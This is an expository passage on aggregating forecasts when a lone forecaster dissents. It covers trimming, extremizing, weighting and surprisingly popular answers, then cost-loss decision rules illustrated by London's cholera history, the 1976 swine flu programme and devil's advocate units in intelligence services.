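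Trimming can also improve calibration. When forecasters disagree widely, their mean tends to be underconfident, meaning too close to the middle. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* (Jose, Grushka-Cockayne and Lichtendahl, 2014) showed that removing the most extreme forecasts corrects some of this. But if the forecasters are all overconfident and have similar opinions, the mean will be overconfident too, and the paper recommends trimming the middle forecasts instead. Both kinds of trimming could beat the plain mean on surveys of professional economists in the United States and Europe.

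Dropping extreme forecasts sometimes doesn't improve accuracy. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that makes ten forecasts for each question. Averaging them without the highest and lowest gave a Brier score of 0.1142, against 0.1140 for the plain mean. Ten runs of the same system probably produce few wild errors for trimming to remove.

Someone who always trims extreme forecasts assumes in advance that a lone dissenter is wrong. That assumption is sensible over hundreds of ordinary questions, but it means the ministry will always ignore a lone bank examiner who has read the loan files.

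### How extremizing can erase a dissenter

Extremizing means moving a combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%. One common formula replaces the probability *p* with

*p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ),

where *a* is greater than 1. This is the same as multiplying the log-odds by *a*.

Extremizing an average forecast can improve it when the forecasters have different evidence. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, imagine a basket containing a fair coin and a coin with two heads. Someone picks a coin at random and flips it, and it lands heads. Anyone who sees the flip should give a 2/3 chance that the coin has two heads. If two people see different flips of the coin and both land heads, each will say 2/3, but the chance given both flips is 4/5. Their average forecast of 2/3 is therefore too low, and extremizing with *a* = 2 raises it to exactly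 4/5. If they both saw the same flip, 2/3 is already right and extremizing would make it worse.

The amount of extremizing should depend on how much information the forecasters share. According to *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), the average forecast of a team working closely together needs little extremizing, while forecasts from very different sources need a lot.

In *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, Powell, Satopää and colleagues (2024) tested extremizing on 462 questions from the Good Judgment Project, with about 500 forecasters for each. Extremizing improved the mean forecast's Brier score from 0.098 to 0.061. It worked because the mean was on the correct side of 50% for about 91% of the questions, so moving it further from 50% usually brought it closer to the truth.

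With *a* = 2.5, the formula turns the ministry's 10.5% into about 0.5%. This is a tenth of the lowest individual forecast, even though one of the ten forecasters thinks the bank will probably fail. The dissenter did raise the result, which would have been 0.06% if all ten had said 5%, but a minister who sees 0.5% is unlikely to guess that anyone disagreed. If the bank fails, the ministry will have used a probability about 22 times lower than the plain mean. Powell and colleagues found a similar trade-off in the real data, where the more accurate methods tended to make more extreme errors.

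The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the nine have separate reasons for thinking the bank is safe, so that together they are much better informed than any one of them. This is false if they all read the same reassuring report. The second is that the forecasters would have said 50% if they had known nothing, which few people would say about a bank failure. If the ministry instead extremizes away from a base rate of 5%, using the same exponent on the log-odds scale, 10.5% becomes 28%. The forecast rises because the group's average was above the base rate, and so counts as evidence of danger.

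### Looking for an informed minority

Powell and colleagues also found a way to extremize without ignoring dissenters. Their algorithm uses skewness, a measure of how lopsided a set of numbers is. If most people say about 10% and a small group says 80%, the forecasts have a long tail on the high side, and the algorithm moves the combined forecast towards that tail. The size of the move depends on past questions. If minorities had usually been wrong on those questions, the algorithm would move the forecast away from the tail instead.

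On the Good Judgment Project's questions, minorities of forecasters were usually well informed. Adjusting for skewness lowered the Brier score from 0.061 to 0.046 and put the forecast on the correct side of 50% for 95% of the questions. The method improved the score less on 500 general knowledge statements, half of them true, from 0.107 to 0.098. The researchers suspect that conclusive evidence is often hard to find, so only a few people have it.

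Fifty dissenters among 500 forecasters are unlikely to have all made the same careless mistake, but one dissenter among ten, the same share, could easily have misread the question.

### Weights based on past scores and contributions

Giving more weight to forecasters with better past scores worked badly in a study of 1,233 volunteers who forecast current events on a public website. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, compared several kinds of weights on 104 events, using the 420 volunteers who had answered at least ten questions. Their scoring scale runs from 0 to 100, and someone who always says 50% scores 75.

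| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Weights by contribution, positive contributors only | 88.3 |
| Plain mean of positive contributors | 86.5 |
| Plain mean of all 420 | 83.7 |
| Weights by past score, 220 people | 80.1 |
| Weights by past score, all 420 | 77.4 |

A forecaster's contribution is the difference between the group's score with that person included and its score without them. Budescu and Chen argue that past scores don't distinguish people well, because on many questions nearly everyone does well or nearly everyone does badly. Their volunteers also chose their own questions, so some probably scored well by picking easy ones. People have a higher contribution when they are right and most of the group is wrong.

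In a further test on 90 new events, contribution weights beat the plain mean on 71 of them. They removed about half of the remaining error on military and political questions but did slightly worse than the mean on economic ones. On professional forecasts of European inflation from 1999 to 2011, contribution weights improved the score by about 7%, and the six best contributors did better still. Even with these weights, the same economists' forecasts of growth were worse than giving every outcome the same probability. Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) later applied the method to a multi-year geopolitical tournament. In its slides, the Good Judgment Project describes the method as favouring people "who have knowledge against the crowd" and says that it works best when forecasters have had training or work in teams.

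But a positive contribution does not show that a forecaster's own probabilities are right. Including the dissenter improves the Brier score of the group's mean by about 0.10 if the ministry's bank fails, and worsens it by less than 0.01 if the bank survives. Someone who regularly says 60% when nine others say 5% will therefore count as a positive contributor as long as the events happen more than about 8% of the time. If they happen 10% of the time, giving this person the same weight as each of the others is almost exactly right, and a 30% weight would make the combined forecast much too high.

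Correcting the dissenter's forecast before weighting it may improve accuracy more than refining the weight. *Are All Experts Equally Good?* (Ban and Mansour, 2018) examined stock analysts' forecasts of company earnings from 2010 to 2016. Giving more weight to analysts with better records and other signs of skill improved accuracy by 3% to 5%, while correcting each analyst's usual error for each company improved it by 15% to 22%. The toy company did much the same when it halved the excitable forecaster's distance from the average. But the analysts' biases were easy to measure because they made new forecasts every quarter, and few people have forecast enough bank failures for their biases to be measured.

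### Cooke's weights and fat-tailed errors

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed another method for panels of experts who estimate quantities, such as the size of a volcanic eruption. Each expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. About fourteen of the questions are tests whose answers the organizers know or will soon know. For a well-calibrated expert, about 5% of the true values fall below the range, 45% between its bottom and the median, 45% between the median and its top, and 5% above it. Experts get more weight if their results are close to this pattern and if their ranges are narrower.

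*Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) gives results for 49 panels. Error is the distance between the forecast and the true value, divided by the true value.

| How the experts' answers were combined | Average error |
|---|---|
| Mean of the experts' medians | 1,472 |
| Median of their combined probability distributions, equal weights | 3.8 |
| The same, weighted by performance | 2.2 |

So most of the improvement came from combining whole distributions instead of single numbers, and performance weights reduced the error further. The average error could reach 1,472 because a few forecasts were wrong by enormous factors.

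Cooke (2026) concludes in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* that experts' errors are fat-tailed, so an average of their single-number estimates may never stabilize, however many experts there are. Adding experts makes the problem worse, because each one adds another chance of a huge error. Suppose nine economists expect a banking crisis to cost $5 billion and one expects $5 trillion. The mean is about $505 billion, which none of them believes and which comes almost entirely from one estimate. If each economist gives a probability distribution instead, the combined forecast will show roughly a 90% chance of a loss in the billions and a 10% chance of one in the trillions, so a minister using it can see the disagreement.

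Other evidence suggests that such errors are less extreme. Lobo and Yao (2025), in *Fat Tails in Human Judgment*, examined more than 169,000 estimates and forecasts in 73 data sets and found somewhat more large errors than a bell curve would produce. They recommend averaging the mean and the median. In the crisis example, that would give $255 billion, so their advice doesn't suit cases as extreme as Cooke's.

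The problem is smaller for probabilities, because no forecast can exceed 100%. A lone dissenter can raise the mean of the ministry's ten forecasts to 14.5% at most. But performance weights are harder to use for probabilities. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) points out that the evidence for these weights comes from estimates of quantities, and that measuring someone's skill with event probabilities takes many more test questions. The study tried weights based on other signs of good judgment, such as the quality of people's reasoning and their openness to changing their minds. Most of these methods beat the plain mean and the median, but most were about as accurate as one another.

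### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a method that works when forecasters have no track record to consult. People give their own answer and guess how others will answer, and the group chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Suppose we ask people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 60% say yes. Most of them know only that it is a large, famous city, and they expect 90% of people to agree. The 40% who say no know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they realize many people don't, so they expect 70% to say yes. On average, people predict that 82% will say yes and 18% no. "No" gets 40%, far more than predicted, so it wins, and it is correct. Prelec told Scientific American's *Hive Mind* that some evidence is widely known and some is concentrated in small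 groups. People with the rarer evidence often know the common view too, so they can predict the majority's answer better than the majority can predict theirs.

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' judgments of skin lesions and the prices of works of art. It made about 21% fewer errors than majority voting. These questions already had answers, and the method chooses an answer without giving a probability. In *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2021) note that it works well for choosing from a short list, but ranking many options this way would mean asking people for too much information. They found that a shortcut using only a few of people's predictions still beat ordinary voting.

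The method could easily go wrong with the ministry's ten forecasters. If the nine expected everybody to say that the bank was safe, one vote for failure would be surprisingly popular, and failure would win whether the dissenter had read the loan files or misread the question. But if the dissenter were a well-known pessimist, everyone would expect that vote, so it would not be surprisingly popular, even if the pessimist had excellent evidence this time.

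### Whether people listen to dissenters

In experiments that the psychologist Ilan Yaniv published in 2004, people estimated the dates of historical events, saw someone else's estimates and could then revise their own. They generally gave more weight to their own first estimate than to the advice, and they gave the advice less weight the further it was from that estimate. Yaniv, Clare Harries and Nigel Harvey also found that people who received several opinions at once tended to discount the one that was far from the rest. Some discounting is reasonable, since a date centuries away from everyone else's is probably wrong. But when an adviser knows as much as we do, giving both estimates equal weight is usually more accurate than favouring our own.

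Groups also neglect information that only one member has. In a common type of experiment, the members of a group share some facts that point to the wrong answer, while each has other facts that together point to the right one. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod reviewed 25 years of these experiments in 2012 and found that groups whose facts were divided this way were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had every fact. The members spent most of their time discussing what they all knew.

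A dissenter who sounds certain may instead get too much weight. In 2004 Paul Price and Eric Stone showed people the forecasts of two imaginary financial advisers. Most preferred the adviser who gave more extreme, overconfident probabilities to the one whose probabilities were moderate and well calibrated. The ministry may therefore give too much weight to a confident television pundit and too little to a quiet bank examiner who gives the same figure.

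### What should change the weight

The weight a dissenting forecast should get depends most on what information each forecaster has, so the same ten forecasts can justify very different conclusions. Suppose all ten forecasters would have put the chance of the bank's failure at 10% if they had known nothing special about it. The evidence behind each forecast of 5% then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.47, and the evidence behind the dissenter's forecast of 60% has a likelihood ratio of 13.5.

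| Where the forecasts came from | Chance that the bank will fail |
|---|---|
| All ten have separate evidence | 0.2% |
| The nine have already taken the dissenter's evidence into account | 5% |
| The nine read one report, and the dissenter has separate evidence | 42% |
| The dissenter has read that report too and knows something more | 60% |

To get 42% from a weighted mean, the ministry would have to give the dissenter about two thirds of the weight. Nine people who read the same report count as one source, so it would be a mistake to give them nine times the dissenter's weight.

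The same applies to dissenters. If an eleventh forecaster also says 60% based on separate evidence, the 42% rises to 91%, but if both dissenters heard the same rumour, it stays at 42%.

The dissenter's record matters most when the ministry can't inspect the evidence. In the earlier example of a thousand forecasters, someone who had called one crash had a 25% chance of being insightful, and someone who had also raised few false alarms had a 69% chance. If the ministry accepts 60% from an insightful forecaster and otherwise goes back to 5%, its forecast would be about 19% for the first person and 43% for the second. The record should cover similar questions, and even a good record is weak evidence about a single forecast. In the 2026 study of written explanations, forecasters' accuracy in one season correlated at 0.70 with their accuracy in the next, but at only 0.13 with the accuracy of a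 single forecast.

The ministry should also find out whether the other nine have considered the dissenter's argument. Hanea and colleagues describe a procedure for this. Each forecaster researches the question, then anonymously gives an estimate and reasons. Everyone then sees all the estimates and reasons, discusses them, and considers arguments for the opposite view. Each forecaster then gives a second anonymous estimate, and the organizers combine these.

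The ministry may learn more from the second round than from any formula. If the nine read the dissenter's evidence and move from 5% to 30%, they probably hadn't known about it. If they stay at 5%, the ministry should ask them why. They may have found a flaw in the evidence, such as loan files that are two years out of date, or they may only be reluctant to change their minds.

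## When to act on a minority warning

The finance ministry may have to decide whether to prepare for the bank's failure before it knows how much weight to give the dissenter. It may not need to know, because the decision also depends on what preparing would cost.

### The cost–loss rule

Suppose the ministry can set up a rescue scheme for $1 billion, and the scheme would prevent a loss of $10 billion if the bank failed. With the scheme, the ministry spends $1 billion whatever happens. Without it, the expected loss is $10 billion multiplied by the chance of failure. If *p* is that chance, *C* the cost of protection and *L* the loss it prevents, protection is worthwhile when

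*pL* > *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ *L*.

The threshold for acting here is 10%. The scheme is worth its price at 12%, where the expected loss is $1.2 billion, but not at 7%, where it is only $0.7 billion. Averaging the ten forecasters' log-odds gave about 7% with equal weights and nearly 13% with 30% of the weight on the dissenter, so a modest increase in the dissenter's weight, to about 22%, is enough to change the decision.

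Meteorologists have used this rule since the 1950s. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, explains that one forecast can serve many users, from those who act on a small chance of a storm to those who wait until it is nearly certain. *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (2023) adds that a forecast is most valuable to users whose ratio of cost to loss equals the base rate, because without it they would have no reason to prefer protecting themselves to taking the risk. If the scheme cost either $100 million or $4 billion, no reasonable weight on the dissenter would change the ministry's decision, so it could stop arguing about the weight.

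*L* is the loss that the measure prevents, which is often much less than the whole loss. If the scheme saved only half of the $10 billion, the threshold would be 20%. Some users compare a stated probability with the threshold without asking how reliable the forecaster is. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) calls this taking the forecast "at face value". At face value, the dissenter's 60% would justify spending up to $6 billion to prevent the full $10 billion loss. If the bank failures to which the dissenter gives 60% happen only 10% of the time, it justifies at most $1 billion.

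### Measures that depend on the cause

Some measures work only if the forecaster's explanation is right, but others work whatever causes the event. A government with money in reserve can spend it after any kind of crash, and fire insurance pays out whether the fire began in the kitchen or the attic.

In the earlier example of the savings bank, the chance of closure was 42%, of which 18 points came from theft by the managers. Suppose the town council can either insure the savers' deposits or replace the managers, and each would cost a quarter of the loss from a closure. The insurance pays out regardless of why the bank closes, so the council should buy it, because the full 42% is above the threshold of 25%. Replacing the managers can prevent only a closure caused by theft, and the chance of that is 18%, so the council should keep them.

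In general, the council should multiply the chance of the event by *s*, the chance that the event, if it comes, will come for the stated reason:

*p* × *s* > *C* ÷ *L*.

The council can use the accountant's forecast for the insurance, where *s* is 100%, while ignoring her claims about embezzlement, but it has to judge her explanation for the managers, where *s* is 43%. Peter Schiff's clients bought assets that suited his theory of the dollar, and many lost money even though the crash he predicted happened.

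Few measures are completely independent of the cause. An insurer that had lent to the same farmers might fail in the same drought. Monitoring usually helps under any explanation, but the choice of what to watch may depend on the explanation.

### Cholera and London's sewers

A measure can also do harm if the explanation behind it is wrong. In the 1840s most British health reformers, led by Edwin Chadwick, thought cholera came from miasma, the foul air given off by filth, so they wanted to get sewage away from houses as fast as possible. According to *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health*, the authorities for a time banned cesspits in towns and sent household and street refuse straight into the rivers. Chadwick knew this polluted the rivers. *Cholera as a 'sanitary test' of British cities, 1831–1866* quotes his view that the harm was insignificant compared with the illness caused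 by leaving filth in crowded districts.

Several companies took London's drinking water from the Thames. People catch cholera by swallowing bacteria from the faeces of those who already have it, so the policy carried the disease into the water supply. About 14,000 Londoners died in the epidemic of 1848–49, roughly twice as many as in 1832, though the city had also grown.

The physician John Snow argued in 1849 that cholera spread through water. During the epidemic of 1854 he compared two companies that supplied water to the same districts of south London. In the first seven weeks, there were 37 deaths per 10,000 houses supplied by the company that had moved its intake upstream of the city's sewage, compared with 315 per 10,000 for the company that still drew from the river in London. The Board of Health answered that it saw "no reason to adopt this belief". *What were the historical reasons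 for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* notes that the reformers had a strong motive to reject Snow's explanation, because they had led the effort to build the sewers that emptied into the Thames.

In the hot summer of 1858 the Thames stank so badly that Parliament could use its committee rooms only with deodorizers. People of all classes loudly predicted cholera, according to *On the Influences of Non-Specific Emanations on the Public Health*, an account from the period. No epidemic came, but the smell frightened Parliament into approving Joseph Bazalgette's new system, which carried the sewage to outfalls well downstream of London. A false alarm, based on the mistaken theory that bad smells cause disease, led to one of the most successful health measures of the century. When cholera returned in 1866, it killed about 5,600 Londoners, mostly in the East End, where the new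 sewers were not yet working and a water company had supplied contaminated water. London never had another major cholera epidemic, thanks partly to the sewers and partly to an 1852 law that made the water companies filter their water and stop taking it from the tidal Thames.

| Measure | If cholera came from bad air | If cholera came from water |
|---|---|---|
| Flush sewage into the river in London | Helps | Harms |
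| Carry sewage downstream of the city | Helps | Helps |
| Filter drinking water | Does nothing | Helps |

*Causal narratives in public health* distinguishes the mechanism that causes a disease from the mechanism by which a measure prevents it. Bazalgette's supporters were wrong about what caused cholera, but his sewers worked because they kept sewage out of the drinking water. An official who could not decide between Chadwick's theory and Snow's could still have seen that building the sewers was safe under either, while flushing sewage into the Thames was safe only if Chadwick was right. If flushing would save 1,000 lives if Chadwick was right and cause 10,000 deaths if Snow was, the official would have had to be at least 91% sure of Chadwick's theory before approving it.

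### The swine flu programme of 1976

In February 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, caught a flu virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. The response is a well-known case of a government acting in full on an uncertain warning, although the warning was not strictly an outlier forecast, because many flu specialists already thought a pandemic was due. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) is an account by two of the officials who ran the programme.

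Tests showed that the virus had spread among more than 200 recruits, and nobody under 50 had antibodies to it. The decision was urgent because manufacturers, who grew vaccine in fertilized hens' eggs, had just finished the season's supply and were about to slaughter the roosters. An official memo recommended vaccinating the whole population, because the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness".

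Congress provided $137 million, and health workers vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks. The virus never appeared outside Fort Dix. In early figures, Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can cause paralysis, appeared about seven times as common among the vaccinated. Later estimates were about one extra case per 100,000 vaccinated people, or some 450 cases in all. Officials halted the programme on 16 December, and Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control, soon lost his job.

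The original decision was defensible under the cost–loss rule. Suppose a pandemic would have killed 70,000 Americans, roughly the toll in 1957, and vaccination would have prevented half of those deaths. Even if the chance of a pandemic was only 2%, vaccination would have saved an expected 700 lives at about $200,000 each, close to the value that American road-safety officials put on a life in the early 1970s. At 10%, the cost would have fallen to about $40,000 per life.

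The officials' mistake was to treat making the vaccine and injecting it as one decision. One member of the government's advisory committee had wanted to stockpile it. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne, who had publicly warned of a pandemic, defends immediate vaccination in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, and Sencer and Millar explain that officials feared the flu would spread faster than they could vaccinate people. That fear was reasonable, since ten weeks of vaccination reached only about a fifth of the population. But the deadline imposed by the roosters applied only to making the vaccine. By October, eight months had passed without a second outbreak, and the case for injecting healthy people had become much weaker.

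### False alarms and tiny probabilities

*Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* describes how the programme also reduced public confidence in the health authorities and had lasting effects on people's willingness to be vaccinated. Evidence from weather warnings is similar. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of recent warnings had been false alarms.

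The rule can take this into account. If a false alarm costs an extra amount *T* in lost trust, the threshold rises to

(*C* + *T*) ÷ (*L* + *T*).

For the finance ministry, a *T* of $500 million would raise the threshold for acting from 10% to about 14%, so a 12% chance of failure would no longer justify the scheme. But *T* depends partly on how officials express the warning. If they say a pandemic has a one in ten chance and none comes, they haven't been shown wrong, but people will remember a confident prediction as a mistake. Sencer and Millar think scientists should have explained the uncertainty themselves instead of leaving it to President Ford, who had himself photographed being vaccinated.

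The rule also seems to fail when someone attaches a tiny probability to an enormous loss. Suppose a stranger says that a new vaccine has a one in a billion chance of ending civilization, a loss we value at $10,000 trillion. Under the rule, we should spend up to $10 million on preventing this. If we hesitate, the stranger can describe something worse. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging".

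The probability is invented. Nobody can tell a one in a billion chance from a one in a trillion chance by thinking about it, and the second figure would cut the sum to $10,000. A different stranger could claim that civilization will end unless everybody takes the vaccine. Small probabilities don't cause this problem when there is evidence for them. Astronomers estimate from craters and surveys of the sky that an asteroid at least a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once in half a million years, and governments have sensibly paid for telescopes to look for the next one. An outlier forecaster who can't supply such evidence has given no reason to prefer one frightening story to the many others.

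### Cheap first steps and signals agreed in advance

A decision-maker usually has options between full protection and none. Suppose the ministry can audit the bank for $20 million. The audit will find trouble in 90% of banks that are going to fail and in 10% of sound ones, and the ministry will set up the rescue scheme only if it finds trouble. The table shows the expected total cost of each policy.

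| Chance of failure before the audit | Do nothing | Set up the scheme now | Audit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.50 billion | $1 billion | $0.21 billion |
| 7% | $0.70 billion | $1 billion | $0.25 billion |
| 12% | $1.20 billion | $1 billion | $0.34 billion |

Auditing first is the cheapest policy for any probability between about 1.5% and 49%, so the ministry can order the audit without deciding whether the dissenter should get a tenth of the weight or a third. Auditing first works only if it leaves enough time to set up the scheme. A measure that takes years to build may have to start while the evidence is still weak.

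The ministry can also decide now which events would make it do more. If a cancelled dividend has a likelihood ratio of 8, as in the earlier example, it would raise a 7% chance of failure to about 38%, far above the threshold. The ministry could agree to set up the scheme on the day the bank cancels its dividend, and to drop the matter if the year ends without trouble. In 1976 the government could have made the vaccine in the spring, trained the staff, and started injections when a second outbreak appeared anywhere in the world. Sencer and Millar concluded that the programme was harder to change or stop because it had become a presidential initiative. A written rule, agreed before anyone's reputation was at stake, might have made it easier to do either.

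The signal has to measure the danger that would justify acting. *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* notes that the official definition of a flu pandemic depended on how far a virus had spread, not on how deadly it was. Several European governments had vaccine contracts that took effect when the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. It declared one in June 2009, but the virus turned out to be much milder than the governments had feared, and they were left with millions of unused doses.

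### Keeping dissent audible

None of these methods helps if the warning never reaches the people who decide. Some organizations therefore appoint a devil's advocate, whose job is to argue against the prevailing view. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared devil's advocates with sincere dissenters in one experiment, described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Participants discussed a compensation case with others whose arguments the researchers had written. Each participant favoured low compensation and learned that two others agreed. A third either agreed too, sincerely wanted high compensation, or argued for it because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical arguments.

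Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter thought more widely, while those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly found more reasons for the view they already held. In a later experiment, groups with a sincere dissenter also produced better solutions than groups with a devil's advocate, even one known to believe the assigned position. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist that even a dissenter who is wrong frees other people to disagree.

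These experiments measured how people thought and what ideas they had, not whether they predicted anything correctly. Assigned criticism has some uses too. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate worked more slowly but from better assumptions than groups that used dialectical inquiry, in which people debate two plans based on opposite assumptions. But an assigned critic would have argued for the same conclusion anyway, so the conclusion isn't evidence, though the arguments can be informative.

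Israel's military intelligence service set up the best-known unit of this kind after failing to foresee the attack by Egypt and Syria in October 1973. INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, a review of a book about the unit's first five decades, reports that the unit was most effective when the head of military intelligence trusted the unit's commander. It also had to keep working with the analysts whose conclusions it challenged. Bar (2024), in *7 October*, writes that the service had since reduced the unit's staff and its commander's rank, and that the unit had lost its relevance by October 2023.

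Even so, its chief argued four times between 21 and 27 September 2023 that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. Two of the warnings were notes to senior military and political leaders. His main reason was that Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations. Hamas attacked on 7 October. The leaders may have discounted his warnings because challenging the consensus was his job, but sincere warnings could be dismissed too. IDA, an American defence research institute, quotes an intelligence sergeant who warned that a Hamas attack plan was no longer only on paper. A senior officer replied, "It sounds imaginary to me." *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) puts much of the blame on political leaders, whose priorities fitted the belief that Hamas wanted quiet.

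The United States considered a similar post after 1973. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) describes how William Colby, the director of central intelligence, asked for a regular way to challenge the consensus. Some officials objected that playing a role drives people to extremes. One asked what policymakers could do with the advocate's view except worry, but policymakers could have ordered the equivalent of an audit. In 1975 General Samuel Wilson proposed a compromise, under which a devil's advocate would examine only reports that were unusually important, clearly controversial or likely to do great harm if wrong. That fits the cost–loss rule, since a small chance of error matters most when the error would do great harm. The advocate would also have collected the views of sincere dissenters. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on the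 proposal. Two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, a later director ordered the creation of a "Red Cell" to think unconventionally.

Since 1971, American diplomats have been able to send objections to senior officials through the Dissent Channel, and the officials must reply. Kopp, a former diplomat, reports that the consulate in Dacca sent the first message, condemning American silence about the Pakistani army's killing of Bengalis. The message had no effect on policy, and the consul general, Archer Blood, was recalled. Diplomats have sent about ten messages a year since then, and only a handful have changed anything. Use has varied by administration. The Foreign Service Journal (2011) reports 75 messages in Jimmy Carter's four years as president and 84 in the next twelve. The historian Hannah Gurman, quoted in The Foreign Service Journal (2013), thinks the channel "does more to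 pacify than empower dissenters".

The channel is for disagreements about policy, and it depends on honest reports from the embassies. *Trust is Gone* (2026), a survey by the diplomats' union, AFSA, received 1,061 responses. Some diplomats said their reports had to match Washington's political views and that unwelcome news went unreported. The people who chose to answer may have been unhappier than their colleagues. But where embassies do leave out bad news, officials in Washington may not learn there is anything to disagree about.
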